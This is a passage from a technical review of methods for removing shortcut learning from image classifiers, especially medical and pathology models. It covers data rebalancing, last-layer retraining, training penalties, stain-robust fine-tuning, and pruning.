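In the same study, Wang and Russakovsky treat under-representation as a second kind of bias. They combined two attributes into one category, such as blond and brown hair into "light hair". One parent model had learned only the first attribute in pre-training, and another had learned only the second. After both were fine-tuned on 128 images with equal numbers of each attribute, the first model's AUC on the second attribute was 0.124 lower than the other model's. With 1,024 images, the difference was 0.036.

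They then skewed the fine-tuning data so that only 10% of the positive images had the unfamiliar attribute. Raising its share to 30% let the disadvantaged parent catch up in 6 of 12 attribute pairs with 128 images, and in 8 of 12 with 1,024. This does not guarantee that balancing will remove a shortcut, because suppressing a misleading feature is a different task from supplying a missing one.

### Why some shortcuts survive balanced data

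Wang and Russakovsky are more optimistic than Salman and colleagues, and say the two studies probably differ because Salman and colleagues froze layers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because some shortcuts in their study also survived full fine-tuning.

The studies also differ in whether the spurious feature appears in the new data. Wang and Russakovsky's fine-tuning sets always included both men and women, so training could correct a reliance on sex. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning removed the model's reliance on a yellow square only when the new data contained squares balanced across classes, as the gradient formula predicts.

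Their balanced faces do not fit this explanation either, since the sensitivity to sex remained. The short training run may partly explain this. Wang and Russakovsky searched for the best learning rate up to 0.1, and Lubana and colleagues found that large learning rates removed shortcuts that small ones kept. The studies also used different measurements. A gap in false positive rates can close on average while individual predictions still depend on sex, which a direct test of sensitivity would detect. Freezing, the absence of the feature and short training are plausible causes, but no experiment has varied them together.

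### Rebalancing in medical data

Balancing the diagnoses can leave the spurious feature unbalanced. According to *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), two common ways to balance classes, drawing the rarer class more often and giving its errors more weight, can lower worst-group accuracy as training continues. The final model may be no better than one trained without class balancing. In the pneumonia example, drawing sick patients more often mostly adds copies of their images that contain the printed word.

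Reweighting can also fail with large networks. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that they may memorise the images that lack the shortcut instead of learning the relevant features. Once the error on a memorised image is close to zero, multiplying it by 12.5 has little effect.

Recent medical results favour combining rebalancing with other methods. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared remedies on three datasets. In one task, finding drusen (small deposits under the retina) in eye scans, the spurious feature was an artificial image filter. All the remedies recovered some of the lost performance, raising AUC by 2% to 5%. In another task, detecting fluid around the lungs in the CheXpert X-rays, the spurious feature was the patient's sex, which had the weakest link to the diagnosis of the three spurious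 features.

Combining rebalancing with a training penalty that discourages features related to the spurious one gave the most consistent results across the three datasets. In one comparison, the combination improved on the penalty alone by 36%. The eye scans and X-rays used for the tasks contained the spurious features, so these gains do not measure how well rebalancing removes a shortcut inherited from pre-training.

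Kina and Petersen treat the chest-drain shortcut as a difference in disease rates. In a hypothetical training set, 90% of patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, compared with 10% of those without one. A model that learns both rates will add about 4.4 to the score of any patient with a drain, whatever the lungs look like. Kina and Petersen counteract this by calibrating the model as if the disease were equally common in both groups. They report that their versions of the method beat every alternative they tested by a large margin. The method doesn't need access to the pre-trained network's weights, which makes it practical for a hospital, but it leaves the underlying features unchanged.

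### Retraining only the last layer

Changing the data can work even when most of the network is frozen. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network as usual on all the available images, then replace its last layer with one trained on a small set in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common. To build that set, they keep every image from the rarest combination and draw the same number at random from each of the others. They repeat the sampling and last-layer training ten times and average the resulting weights.

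One image test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In training, 95% of the birds had the matching background. The other tested hair colour in CelebA, where blond men are rare. The figures are percentages. Group DRO is an established method that gives extra weight to the worst-performing group throughout training.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
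|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| New last layer on balanced data | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |

Retraining the last layer almost doubled worst-group accuracy on CelebA and roughly matched a method that needs group labels for the whole training set. Average accuracy fell by about four percentage points in both tests, because the background and the person's sex no longer helped the model classify typical images.

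Retraining the last layer can work whenever the features contain the tag and the lesion in different proportions. The network in the earlier example of frozen features had only one feature, 0.4·lesion + 1.2·tag, so no last layer could separate the two. If it also had a feature equal to 1·lesion + 0.2·tag, a last layer with weights of about −0.18 and 1.07 would cancel the tag and leave a lesion weight of 1. Balanced data lead training to those weights.

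Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether real networks have such features by training one on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had the matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A second network, trained on balanced backgrounds, scored 94.7% on the same grey images. So the first network had learned to recognise birds almost as well as the second, although it relied on the background when there was one.

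Retraining the last layer fails if the network hasn't learned the useful features. In a harder test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, the network learned too little about vehicles for a new last layer to tell them apart. It learned the vehicle features well when 1% of the images broke the pattern. Retraining also recovered the useful feature when the bottom half held something simpler, such as a coat or a dress, even if the digit always matched it in training.

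Training a new last layer reduced ImageNet models' heavy reliance on texture much less than training the whole network did. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 21.4% of test images by shape when shape and texture conflicted. A new last layer trained on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on the altered pictures raised the share classified by shape to 81.4%. The texture preference came from pre-training, so it is closer to an inherited shortcut than the shortcuts in the bird and hair tests, which the networks learned from the task's own images.

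A hospital could combine the two approaches by fine-tuning every layer on all its images and then retraining the last layer on a balanced subset. Retraining the last layer takes minutes on one graphics processor, even for 1.2 million images. But Salman and colleagues' test with frozen features suggests that this retraining may not remove the model's reliance on a tag if the features mix the tag thoroughly with anatomy.

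### Mixing a few new images with many old ones

A hospital may have only a handful of images that break the pattern. A last layer trained on so few is likely to fit their random details. Xue, Payani and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings*, address this by combining the features of each older, or source, image with those of a random new, or target, image that has the same label:

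z = (1 − s)·φ(x_source) + s·φ(x_target)

They then train a last layer on the mixed features. At s = 0 the method uses only the source data, and at s = 1 it is the same as retraining on the new images alone. If the tag is balanced in the new images, mixing reduces the average of label × tag to (1 − s) times its value in the source data. A larger s therefore weakens the shortcut more, but it also makes the last layer more sensitive to noise in the few new images.

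Xue and colleagues' theory predicts that an intermediate value of s works best. The best value is larger when the source data are more skewed and smaller when the new images are fewer or noisier. On eight datasets, including one of tissue images from different hospitals, their method outperformed the alternatives by an average of 4.3% with two new images per category and 3.9% with four.

For those results, the researchers chose s using a large validation set. When they used only the few new images instead, accuracy usually fell by less than 10%, and the method still did best. A version that replaces the source images with the average features of each category did slightly worse but still beat the other methods. A developer could publish these averages without releasing patients' scans, though they would help only hospitals with the same categories. All versions leave φ unchanged, so they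 can reduce a shortcut only if the last layer can separate it from the useful features.

### Hiding what the model relies on

Masking usually requires someone to know which area to cover. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) use heat maps to choose the area automatically in *MaskTune*. They train a model in the usual way, then make a heat map of pixel importance for every training image. They black out the pixels whose importance is more than two standard deviations above that image's mean, and train for one more pass on the masked images at a low learning rate. Hiding the pixels the model relied on most forces it to use other features. A higher learning rate or further passes made the model forget useful features.

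On CelebA hair colour, this raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 78.0%, compared with 55.0% for the best alternative that used no group labels. Average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 80.8% to 86.4%. Before that test, the team had corrected mislabelled birds and removed pictures that contained both kinds of bird. The team reports that these corrections raised worst-group accuracy under ordinary training from 60% to 80.8%, a larger gain than the method produced.

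MaskTune removes evidence from the training images, so the model can learn to use better evidence without losing an inherited shortcut. This is consistent with Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' theory, which requires the final model to be at least as complex as the original one but doesn't require it to stop using the original evidence.

The heat map can also lead MaskTune to cover the wrong area. If a model already relies on the lesion, MaskTune will cover the lesion and keep the label "sick", which rewards the model for finding a hospital tag instead. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also fail when a device slightly changes every pixel in some of the images, because no small area contains the cue. Differences between scanners often have this effect.

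Comparing the models before and after masking can help identify less reliable predictions. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities and withhold a prediction when the product is low. A hospital could send those cases to a radiologist. On pictures of cats and dogs, withholding about 10% of predictions reduced the error rate from 4.8% to 1.9%. However, the pictures had no known shortcut, so the test doesn't show that disagreement between the models identifies errors caused by shortcuts.

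### Creating pairs of images

A team can make pairs by pasting a tag onto its own images or swapping one hospital's tag for another's. It can also keep the tag and change the disease. In the two-input model, a pair with the same tag and opposite diagnoses also gives an average gradient of w2, because the tag appears equally often with both labels. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used pairs of this second kind, matching 32 pictures of women with 32 copies that had a different hair colour.

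Image generators make such edits possible for X-rays. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that adds a chosen abnormality to a real X-ray. It combines RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator, with an existing image editor, and neither needs further training. The paper's main concern is that a model trained to detect many findings at once can use one finding as a sign of another because the two often occur together. The models' responses to the edited X-rays suggested that current models of this kind may do this.

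If every sick image in the pairs has been edited by the generator and every healthy one is a real X-ray, traces of the generator become a new spurious feature. A team can reduce this risk by passing both images in each pair through the same software. A radiologist also needs to check that each edit changed only the intended finding, because a generator trained on hospital data may add a chest drain along with a collapsed lung.

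### Curating the pre-training data

Filtering tagged images out of the pre-training data can prevent a shortcut that the same filtering would leave in place during fine-tuning. A network trained from scratch starts with small random weights, so a zero gradient leaves the tag weight close to zero, not at 1.2. Lu and colleagues' edits to ImageNet and RadImageNet also changed which shortcuts their models learned later. Filtering is not a complete safeguard, because Salman and colleagues' comparison model was slightly sensitive to people without having seen any.

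Scale makes changing the training data difficult. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) calls correction during the pre-training of large models costly and often impractical, above all for teams without large computers. Inspecting the data is also slow. The network that Chen and colleagues reused was trained on 224,316 X-rays. Checking each one for a single known tag, at five seconds an image, would take one person about eight working weeks.

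A hospital can at least choose between pre-trained models. Wang and Russakovsky compared a model pre-trained on ImageNet with one pre-trained on GeoDE, a collection of photographs from a wider range of countries. They fine-tuned both on 128 pictures of household objects. Of these, 10% came from Dollar Street, another geographically diverse collection, and the rest came from COCO. On Dollar Street test pictures, the GeoDE model was right 13.1% of the time and the ImageNet model 8.4%. Increasing Dollar Street's share to 20%, which meant using about 13 more of its pictures, raised the ImageNet model's accuracy to 21.7%.

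In this test, a few relevant images in fine-tuning helped more than a better source dataset. The comparison is not quite even, because the 13.1% is for a GeoDE model with the original 10%. The scores are also surprisingly low, given that Wang and Russakovsky counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five, and five random guesses from the 15 objects would include the right one a third of the time.

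Wang and Russakovsky argue that developers should document their pre-training data and any known biases. A list of datasets lets a hospital check whether its test images were in the pre-training data. The documentation of MedImageInsight and MedSigLIP made this check possible for Kina and Petersen's X-rays. Predicting a shortcut requires more detail, such as the rate of each diagnosis by hospital, scanner and ward. In Zech and colleagues' data, the large difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals would have been a warning before anyone trained a model.

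### The cost of an unknown feature

Balancing, reweighting and pairing all require someone to name the feature and record which images have it. Zheng, Ye and Zhang point out in *ShortcutProbe* that such labels need costly human annotation. A hospital that doesn't know which feature to look for might try to balance every feature it has recorded, but the number of groups doubles with each yes-or-no feature. Six features and a diagnosis make 128 groups. Chen and colleagues' 4,172 X-rays would average 33 per group, and many groups would be empty.

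Collecting images from more hospitals and scanners is less precise but needs no such list. It weakens a correlation only if the new sites don't share it, and each site can add its own markers. Correcting one bias can also worsen another. If a team balances its portable X-rays by adding ones of healthy patients from a second hospital, that hospital's tag becomes a sign of health. Wang and Russakovsky corrected one bias at a time and left open how to choose a dataset when several corrections conflict.

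## Training penalties that target the shortcut

A team can also leave the training images as they are and change the loss. It adds a penalty that grows when the model relies on the spurious feature, so that training minimises

L = L_diagnosis + λ · L_penalty

where L_diagnosis is the ordinary loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Connectivity-based fine-tuning is one method of this kind. Three other families of penalty differ in how they measure reliance on the feature and in which labels they need.

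In the model with a lesion weight and a tag weight, ordinary training on untagged images leaves the tag weight w2 at 1.2. A penalty of ½·w2² with λ = 1 adds a gradient of w2, which shrinks the tag weight as fast as balanced data would. The penalty works even when the tag always matches the diagnosis. In that case, after 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the tag weight is about 0.01 and the lesion weight has risen to 0.98.

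In a deep network no single weight represents the tag, so the penalty has to measure the model's reliance in some other way.

### Adversarial removal

Adversarial removal uses a second network, the adversary, which tries to predict the scanner from the main model's features. Training alternates between two steps. First the adversary learns to recognise the scanner while the features stay fixed. Then the adversary stays fixed while the main model changes its features to keep the diagnosis accurate and make the scanner harder to recognise. The simplest loss for the second step is

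L = L_diagnosis − λ · L_scanner

where L_scanner is the adversary's error. The minus sign rewards features that increase this error.

This loss has a flaw. With two scanners, an adversary that is always wrong reveals the scanner as clearly as one that is always right. A confusion loss avoids the problem by rewarding features that leave the adversary undecided:

L_confusion = −(1/K) · Σ_k log p_k

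Here K is the number of scanners and p_k is the probability the adversary gives to scanner k. With two scanners, the loss is 1.20 if the adversary gives one of them a probability of 90%, whether or not it is the correct one. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when both probabilities are 50%.

Dinsdale and colleagues used adversarial training to suppress differences between MRI scanners, and Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used it to suppress artifacts in photographs of skin lesions. Every image the adversary is trained on needs a scanner or artifact label, but nobody has to mark where the cue appears, so the method suits cues spread over the whole image.

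The images used to train the adversary don't need a diagnosis, so a hospital could take them from public collections. A hospital with only one scanner may have to, because the adversary needs images from several scanners to learn to distinguish them. If the adversary fails to identify the scanner, that is only weak evidence that the scanner information has been removed. A small or poorly trained adversary may miss information that a new classifier, trained afterwards on the same features, would find.

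### Gradient penalties

A gradient penalty needs a direction u in the network's features that represents the artifact. One simple way to find it is to average the features of images with the artifact, average those of images without it, and subtract. The penalty is then

L_penalty = average of (∇s · u)²

where ∇s is the gradient of the diagnostic score with respect to the features. The product ∇s · u measures how much the score would change if the features moved a little in the direction of the artifact. RR-ClArC is a method of this type. Related ClArC methods remove the direction from the features instead.

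The artifact labels can come from a small set of images, as long as some have the artifact and some don't. The remaining training images need only a diagnosis label. This makes a gradient penalty attractive for inherited shortcuts, because a team could find the artifact's direction using images with pasted tags, then fine-tune on its own untagged X-rays.

The penalty's effectiveness depends on how well the direction represents the shortcut. A single direction may represent a printed tag well but not a diffuse difference between scanners. The features can also change during fine-tuning, so a direction that represented the tag at the start may no longer do so by the end. Training only the layers after the one where the direction was measured avoids this problem, but leaves the earlier features unchanged.

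### Contrastive losses

A contrastive loss compares pairs of images. For an image i and an image p that should have similar features, the loss is

ℓ(i, p) = −log( e^{s(i,p)/τ} / Σ_a e^{s(i,a)/τ} )

where s is the similarity of two images' features, τ is a small constant, and the sum covers every candidate a that the software compares with i. Suppose p has a similarity of 0.6 and two other candidates have 0.5. With τ = 0.07, the fraction is 68% and the loss is 0.39. Raising the similarity of p to 0.8 increases the fraction to 97% and lowers the loss to 0.03.

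To weaken a shortcut, a team chooses pairs of images that share a diagnosis but differ in the artifact. The loss then falls as the features depend less on the artifact.

In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) used this approach on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They kept a medical image-text model, BiomedCLIP, frozen and trained a small network on top of it. An expert first marked ten images for each combination of diagnosis and artifact, 40 in total. The software then labelled each remaining image by whether its features were closer to the average features of the marked images with the artifact or of those without it. These labels had an AUC of 0.973 for medical devices in X-rays and 0.809 for rulers in the skin photographs.

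The SpurCon loss adds up ℓ(i, p) over three sets of pairs:

L = Σ_i Σ_k (α_k / |P_k(i)|) · Σ_p ℓ(i, p), with p in P_k(i)

The two images in each pair have the same diagnosis. A pair gets the highest weight, α = 4, if both images are of the same patient and only one has the artifact. The weight is 2 if they are of the same patient and both have the artifact or both lack it, and 1 if they are of different patients. The method therefore also uses patient identifiers, which most hospitals have.

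For the X-rays, Nadir and colleagues used CheXpert images to detect a collapsed lung. About 96% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a medical device in the image, compared with about 1% of those with no finding. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Just Train Twice" trains a second model with extra weight on the first one's mistakes. "Contrastive adapters" is an earlier contrastive method.

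| Method | X-rays, worst group | X-rays, average | Skin, worst group | Skin, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier on frozen features | 35.6 | 63.9 | 0.0 | 98.2 |
| Same classifier, reweighted by group | 71.0 | 80.0 | 58.6 | 74.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 57.3 | 71.1 | 51.0 | 91.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 58.6 | 69.3 | 26.9 | 61.2 |
| Contrastive adapters | 50.8 | 67.2 | 24.6 | 68.3 |
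| SpurCon | 73.0 | 80.7 | 65.0 | 80.3 |

SpurCon has the highest worst-group accuracy on both datasets, but most of the improvement comes from reweighting. On X-rays, reweighting alone raised worst-group accuracy from 35.6% to 71.0%, and SpurCon, which also reweights its final classifier, added two points. The other three methods used ImageNet or CLIP networks instead of BiomedCLIP, so their lower scores may be partly due to less suitable features.

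We can infer little about rulers from the zero for skin lesions, because only 115 of the 6,345 test photographs showed a malignant lesion, and a model that called every lesion benign would also have an average accuracy of 98.2%. SpurCon beat reweighting by 6.4 points on this dataset, a larger margin than on X-rays, but this advantage depends on good artifact labels. When Nadir and colleagues corrupted 20% of the automatic labels, SpurCon's worst-group accuracy fell to 54.7%, below the reweighted classifier's original 58.6%.

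### Naming the shortcut in words

A model trained on images and text offers another way to specify a shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* used an object detector to list the objects in each picture, then calculated CLIP's accuracy on pictures with and without each object. CLIP recognised baby pacifiers far more often when a baby was in the picture. A person still had to decide whether such an object was spurious or a legitimate part of the category.

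The team then trained only the layers that connect CLIP's image and text networks. The loss uses ℓ(i, p) several times, first to pull together images of the same category and then to do the same for texts. Another term handles the spurious feature by pulling together pictures of water birds on water and pushing them away from pictures of water birds on land, whereas SpurCon would merge the two groups. This term needs a background label for every image, but a version that separates text descriptions instead of images needs only the name of the background.

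The table shows accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent, for two versions of CLIP. Ordinary training here means training with a standard classification loss.

| Method | ResNet-50, worst group | ResNet-50, average | Transformer, worst group | Transformer, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 44.9 | 90.8 | 34.0 | 88.5 |
| Ordinary training | 54.4 | 93.5 | 58.1 | 96.8 |
| Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss | 77.1 | 81.3 | 89.7 | 97.2 |
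| Group DRO | 73.7 | 83.3 | 90.8 | 94.1 |
| Penalty with background labels | 77.5 | 83.2 | 90.5 | 96.9 |
| Penalty with text only | 77.5 | 84.7 | 89.7 | 97.1 |

Training with the penalty did much better than ordinary training, but at most 0.8 points better than training with CLIP's own loss, which has no term for the background. With the ResNet-50, the improvement also came with a drop of about ten points in average accuracy. The researchers rely more on heat maps, which overlapped better with the birds after training with the penalty, but Clark and colleagues' results give reason to be cautious about such maps.

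The pacifier test comes closer to testing an inherited shortcut, because CLIP had the weakness before fine-tuning, when its accuracy on pacifiers without a baby was 30.8%. Fine-tuning on pacifiers and water bottles raised the accuracy of the worst group to 96.2%, with or without the penalty. The test set had only 50 pictures of pacifiers, too few to reveal a small difference.

### How pathology models encode the hospital

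Pathology provides a stronger test of these penalties because public datasets include images of the same tissue from several scanners. Laboratories preserve the tissue, cut it into thin sections, stain it (usually pink and purple) and scan it, and each step varies between hospitals. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that pre-training without labels captures any difference in the data, including technical ones.

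*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that every model tested strongly represented the medical centre. According to a summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy from the features of nine of the ten models. Diagnostic errors tended to involve tissue of another type from the same centre.

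PathoROB, the benchmark that Kömen and colleagues built, measures the problem with a robustness index. For each image patch, the software finds the patches with the most similar features and counts two kinds of neighbour:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours that have the same tissue class but come from another centre, and OS is the number that come from the same centre but have another tissue class. The index excludes neighbours that share both, because either the tissue class or the centre could explain the similarity. If SO is 600 and OS is 400, the index is 600 / (600 + 400) = 0.6. An index of 1 means that no neighbour shares only the centre.

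The 20 models in PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877, but averages can hide severe failures. Phikon-v2, an openly available model, averaged 0.47 but scored only 0.019 on lymph-node images from five Dutch centres. On those images, 98% of the neighbours counted in the score came from the same centre as the patch but had a different diagnosis.

Kömen and colleagues found that models with a low index also performed worse at new centres and made potentially dangerous errors in clinical tasks, such as searching for similar cases. The rankings do not seem to depend on a single dataset. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a different robustness measure ranked 20 models similarly on three benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90.

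### Fine-tuning without labels

In July 2026, researchers at Waiv and the Technical University of Munich fine-tuned ten pathology models to suppress the effects of scanners and stains. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports that this raised the average index from 0.72 to 0.87 without diagnostic labels. The index improved for every model, including on the lymph-node images, which came from five centres absent from the fine-tuning data. The preprint does not give the loss function, the training data or the method for pairing images, so other researchers cannot repeat the procedure.

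*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* fully specifies a later method, SPECTRA. Its developers used PLISM, a public dataset of 46 types of human tissue. Laboratories applied 13 stains and scanned each result on seven scanners, producing 91 slides with the same 16,278 locations on each.

At each step, the software picks two combinations of scanner and stain, and 900 locations. It takes a patch from the first slide and has to find the same location among the 900 patches from the second. The loss is ℓ(i, p), where p is the matching location and the candidates are all 900 patches. Every candidate has the same scanner and stain, so recognising them does not help. Only the tissue can identify the match, and features that vary with the scanner make the match harder to find. (The full loss applies this to two summaries of each patch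 and adjusts the weights of candidates from similar tissue.)

SPECTRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains LoRA adapters, small additions to every layer that total less than 5% of the network's size. After training, it merges the adapters into the original weights, so a hospital can use the new model exactly like the old one.

The two methods gave very similar results on the five models that both teams tested. The table shows the average robustness index.

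| Model | Before | Waiv method | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA's scores are somewhat optimistic because its developers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. In a separate test, which used scanners and stains kept out of training, each model had to find a matching patch among 256. The seven models' success rates rose from 75–98% to more than 99% across scanners, and from 56–83% to 88–93% across stains. The tissue was the same as in training, so the test shows that the method extends to new scanners and stains, but not whether it extends to new tissue.

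Fine-tuning worked better for some models than for others. With the Waiv method, an older model called Phikon improved only from 0.48 to 0.63, and it still scored just 0.24 on the lymph-node images.

### Why this works when ordinary fine-tuning does not

These results fit the earlier finding that shortcuts often survive ordinary fine-tuning when they cause no errors on the new data. SPECTRA's loss penalises sensitivity to the scanner on every pair of slides, whether or not that sensitivity would affect a diagnosis.

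In the two-input model, a patient's score with hospital A's tag differs by 2·w2 from the same patient's score with hospital B's tag, so penalizing this difference shrinks only the tag weight, w2.

The speed of the change supports this explanation. The best SPECTRA models appeared after 100 to 200 training steps, before the learning rate reached its maximum. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't need to be long or change many weights if its objective directly opposes the unwanted feature. A stricter test would be to fine-tune the same models on the same slides with an ordinary diagnostic loss and compare the index.

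Fine-tuning also changed the network's intermediate layers. The Waiv team measured how well each layer of H-Optimus-0 could match tissue across scanners. The fine-tuned network reached a given accuracy about eight layers earlier than the original.

### Stain normalisation and batch correction

Stain normalisation, an older remedy, leaves the model unchanged and instead adjusts the colours of each image to resemble a reference slide. It can reduce differences between dyes, but it doesn't correct a scanner's sharpness or compression, and it may remove colour that matters for the diagnosis.

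Statistical batch correction works on the features instead. In its simplest form, it subtracts each centre's average:

z′ = z − (average of z at that centre) + (average of z overall)

ComBat, a well-known version from genetics, also adjusts how widely the values spread. *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* notes that researchers designed such methods for tables of numbers, which limits their direct use on tissue images. A foundation model's features form such a table, so a team can apply the correction to them. The correction requires enough slides from each new hospital to estimate the average, whereas a fine-tuned model can process the first slide from that hospital straight away.

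Kömen and colleagues tested both remedies and found that they reduced the risk of serious errors but did not eliminate it. Even when both were used together, performance dropped between centres.

The Waiv team's measurements suggest why batch correction helps only partly. When the team plotted the features of 225 patches from seven scanners, each scanner's points formed much the same shape in a different position, as if the scanner had added a constant. Subtracting each scanner's average would correct such a shift. But the plot shows only two dimensions of one model, and the layer-by-layer test suggested that robust matching depends on changes throughout the network. The team did not run batch correction on the same models, so it is unclear how much of the gap it would close.

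Less demanding changes to training may also be enough for some tasks. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports that several foundation models performed well with new stains and scanners when diagnosing soft-tissue tumours, particularly if training included a few slides with varied stains. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small adapter on strongly altered images and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features.

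### When disease and hospital are correlated

The main objection to all these penalties is that they can erase real evidence of disease. Suppose two hospitals have the same number of patients, and 90% are sick at hospital A but only 10% at hospital B. An adversary given only the lesion can predict the hospital correctly 90% of the time. To prevent this, training would have to remove information about the lesion from the features, as well as information about the tag.

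Batch correction has the same problem. If the lesion feature is +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, its average is +0.8 at hospital A and −0.8 at hospital B. Subtracting each hospital's average gives the following values.

| Patient | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, hospital A | +1 | +0.2 |
| Healthy, hospital A | −1 | −1.8 |
| Sick, hospital B | +1 | +1.8 |
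| Healthy, hospital B | −1 | −0.2 |

A gradient penalty can make the model score a sick patient at hospital A almost the same as a healthy patient at hospital B. If the team finds the artifact direction by subtracting one hospital's average features from the other's, the direction includes some of the lesion signal. Training on untagged images then produces a lesion weight of 1 and a tag weight of −0.8, so hospital A's tag lowers the model's disease score.

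Comparing only patients with the same diagnosis solves the problem in this example. Among healthy patients, images from the two hospitals differ only in the tag, so the average difference gives the right direction. An adversary can likewise learn from a set of images in which the disease is equally common at both hospitals. The two images in each SpurCon pair always share a diagnosis. All these solutions need diagnostic labels and at least some patients who break the pattern.

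PLISM avoids the correlation without labels because every tissue appears with every scanner and stain, so the scanner carries no information about the disease. Images match exactly only across scanners. A laboratory can't easily stain one section 13 times, so different stains use neighbouring sections, which contain slightly different cells. Training the model to treat neighbouring sections as identical could teach it to ignore small but real differences.

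The Waiv team answers the objection by pointing out that performance improved after fine-tuning. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, with gains for all ten models, and the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. The researchers conclude that the features linked to scanners and stains were mostly noise. The improvements are modest, and much smaller than the 43% improvement in the abstract, which appears to be based on the models' rankings. The gains make a large loss of useful information unlikely, but performance on a few tasks may have worsened even though the average rose.

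SPECTRA improved most scores, but accuracy in classifying tissue from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. In that collection, each code for a tissue's source stands for one institution and one cancer type, so a model that recognises the source can infer the cancer. The lower scores could mean that the models had lost this shortcut, or that they had lost real information about the tissue. SPECTRA's developers say their experiments cannot distinguish the two. Testing the models on several cancer types from the same institution would help to do so, because recognising the institution would then give no advantage.

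## Pruning and editing the network

Most training penalties need images with the spurious feature, or at least a name for it. A hospital that downloads a model may have neither. It may test the model on a small set of its own images and find nothing wrong, because none of them contains the tag that the model learned to rely on in pre-training.

The hospital can still edit the network directly. The simplest edit is pruning, which weakens or removes parts of a trained network. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) introduces explanation-guided exposure minimisation (EGEM), which weakens the parts that the network doesn't use on the clean images.

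### Weakening what the clean images don't use

EGEM has two aims. The edited model should reach its answers on the clean images in the same way as the original, and it should respond as little as possible to anything else. It therefore minimises the average, over the clean images, of

‖R(x, θ) − R(x, θ_old)‖² + Ω(x, θ)

Here θ_old denotes the original weights and θ the edited weights. R is an explanation of the model's answer for image x, such as an LRP heat map. Ω is the model's "exposure", or how strongly it would respond to changes in the input, including changes that never occur in the clean images.

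Solving this for a whole network at once is impractical, so Linhardt and colleagues treat each layer separately. In a simple form of LRP, neuron i contributes a_i · w_ij · d_j to the score through neuron j in the next layer. The activation of neuron i is a_i, the weight between the two neurons is w_ij, and d_j measures how much the input to neuron j matters to the score. For each weight, EGEM minimises the average of

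(a_i · w_ij · d_j − a_i · w_old · d_j)² + λ · (w_ij · d_j)²

The squared difference keeps the neuron's contribution close to its original value. The λ term shrinks the weight. Because it doesn't contain a_i, it applies even if neuron i is never active on the clean images. If a_i and d_j are independent, d_j cancels out, and setting the derivative to zero gives

w = c · w_old, where c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

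E[a²] is the neuron's average squared activation on the clean images. In a convolutional network, the software multiplies each channel (feature map) by its own c. The table shows the result for λ = 0.1.

| Mean squared activation on clean images | Strength kept |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 1% |
| 0 | 0% |

A channel that detects only hospital tags would have a value near zero on untagged images, so EGEM would almost switch it off. Weight decay also shrinks unused weights, but far more slowly.

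### Pruning in principal-component space

EGEM works less well if the same neurons respond to both the tag and the lungs. For example, if one neuron computes lesion + tag and another computes lesion − tag, both have a mean squared activation of 1 on untagged images. EGEM therefore keeps 91% of each, and the difference between them still reveals the tag.

Linhardt and colleagues' second version, PCA-EGEM, uses principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons that vary most across the clean images. It computes

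h_k = U_kᵀ(a − ā)

where a is the list of activations, ā is its average over the clean images, and U_k is the kth combination of neurons. The method multiplies each h_k by E[h_k²] / (E[h_k²] + λ), then converts the results back into activations.

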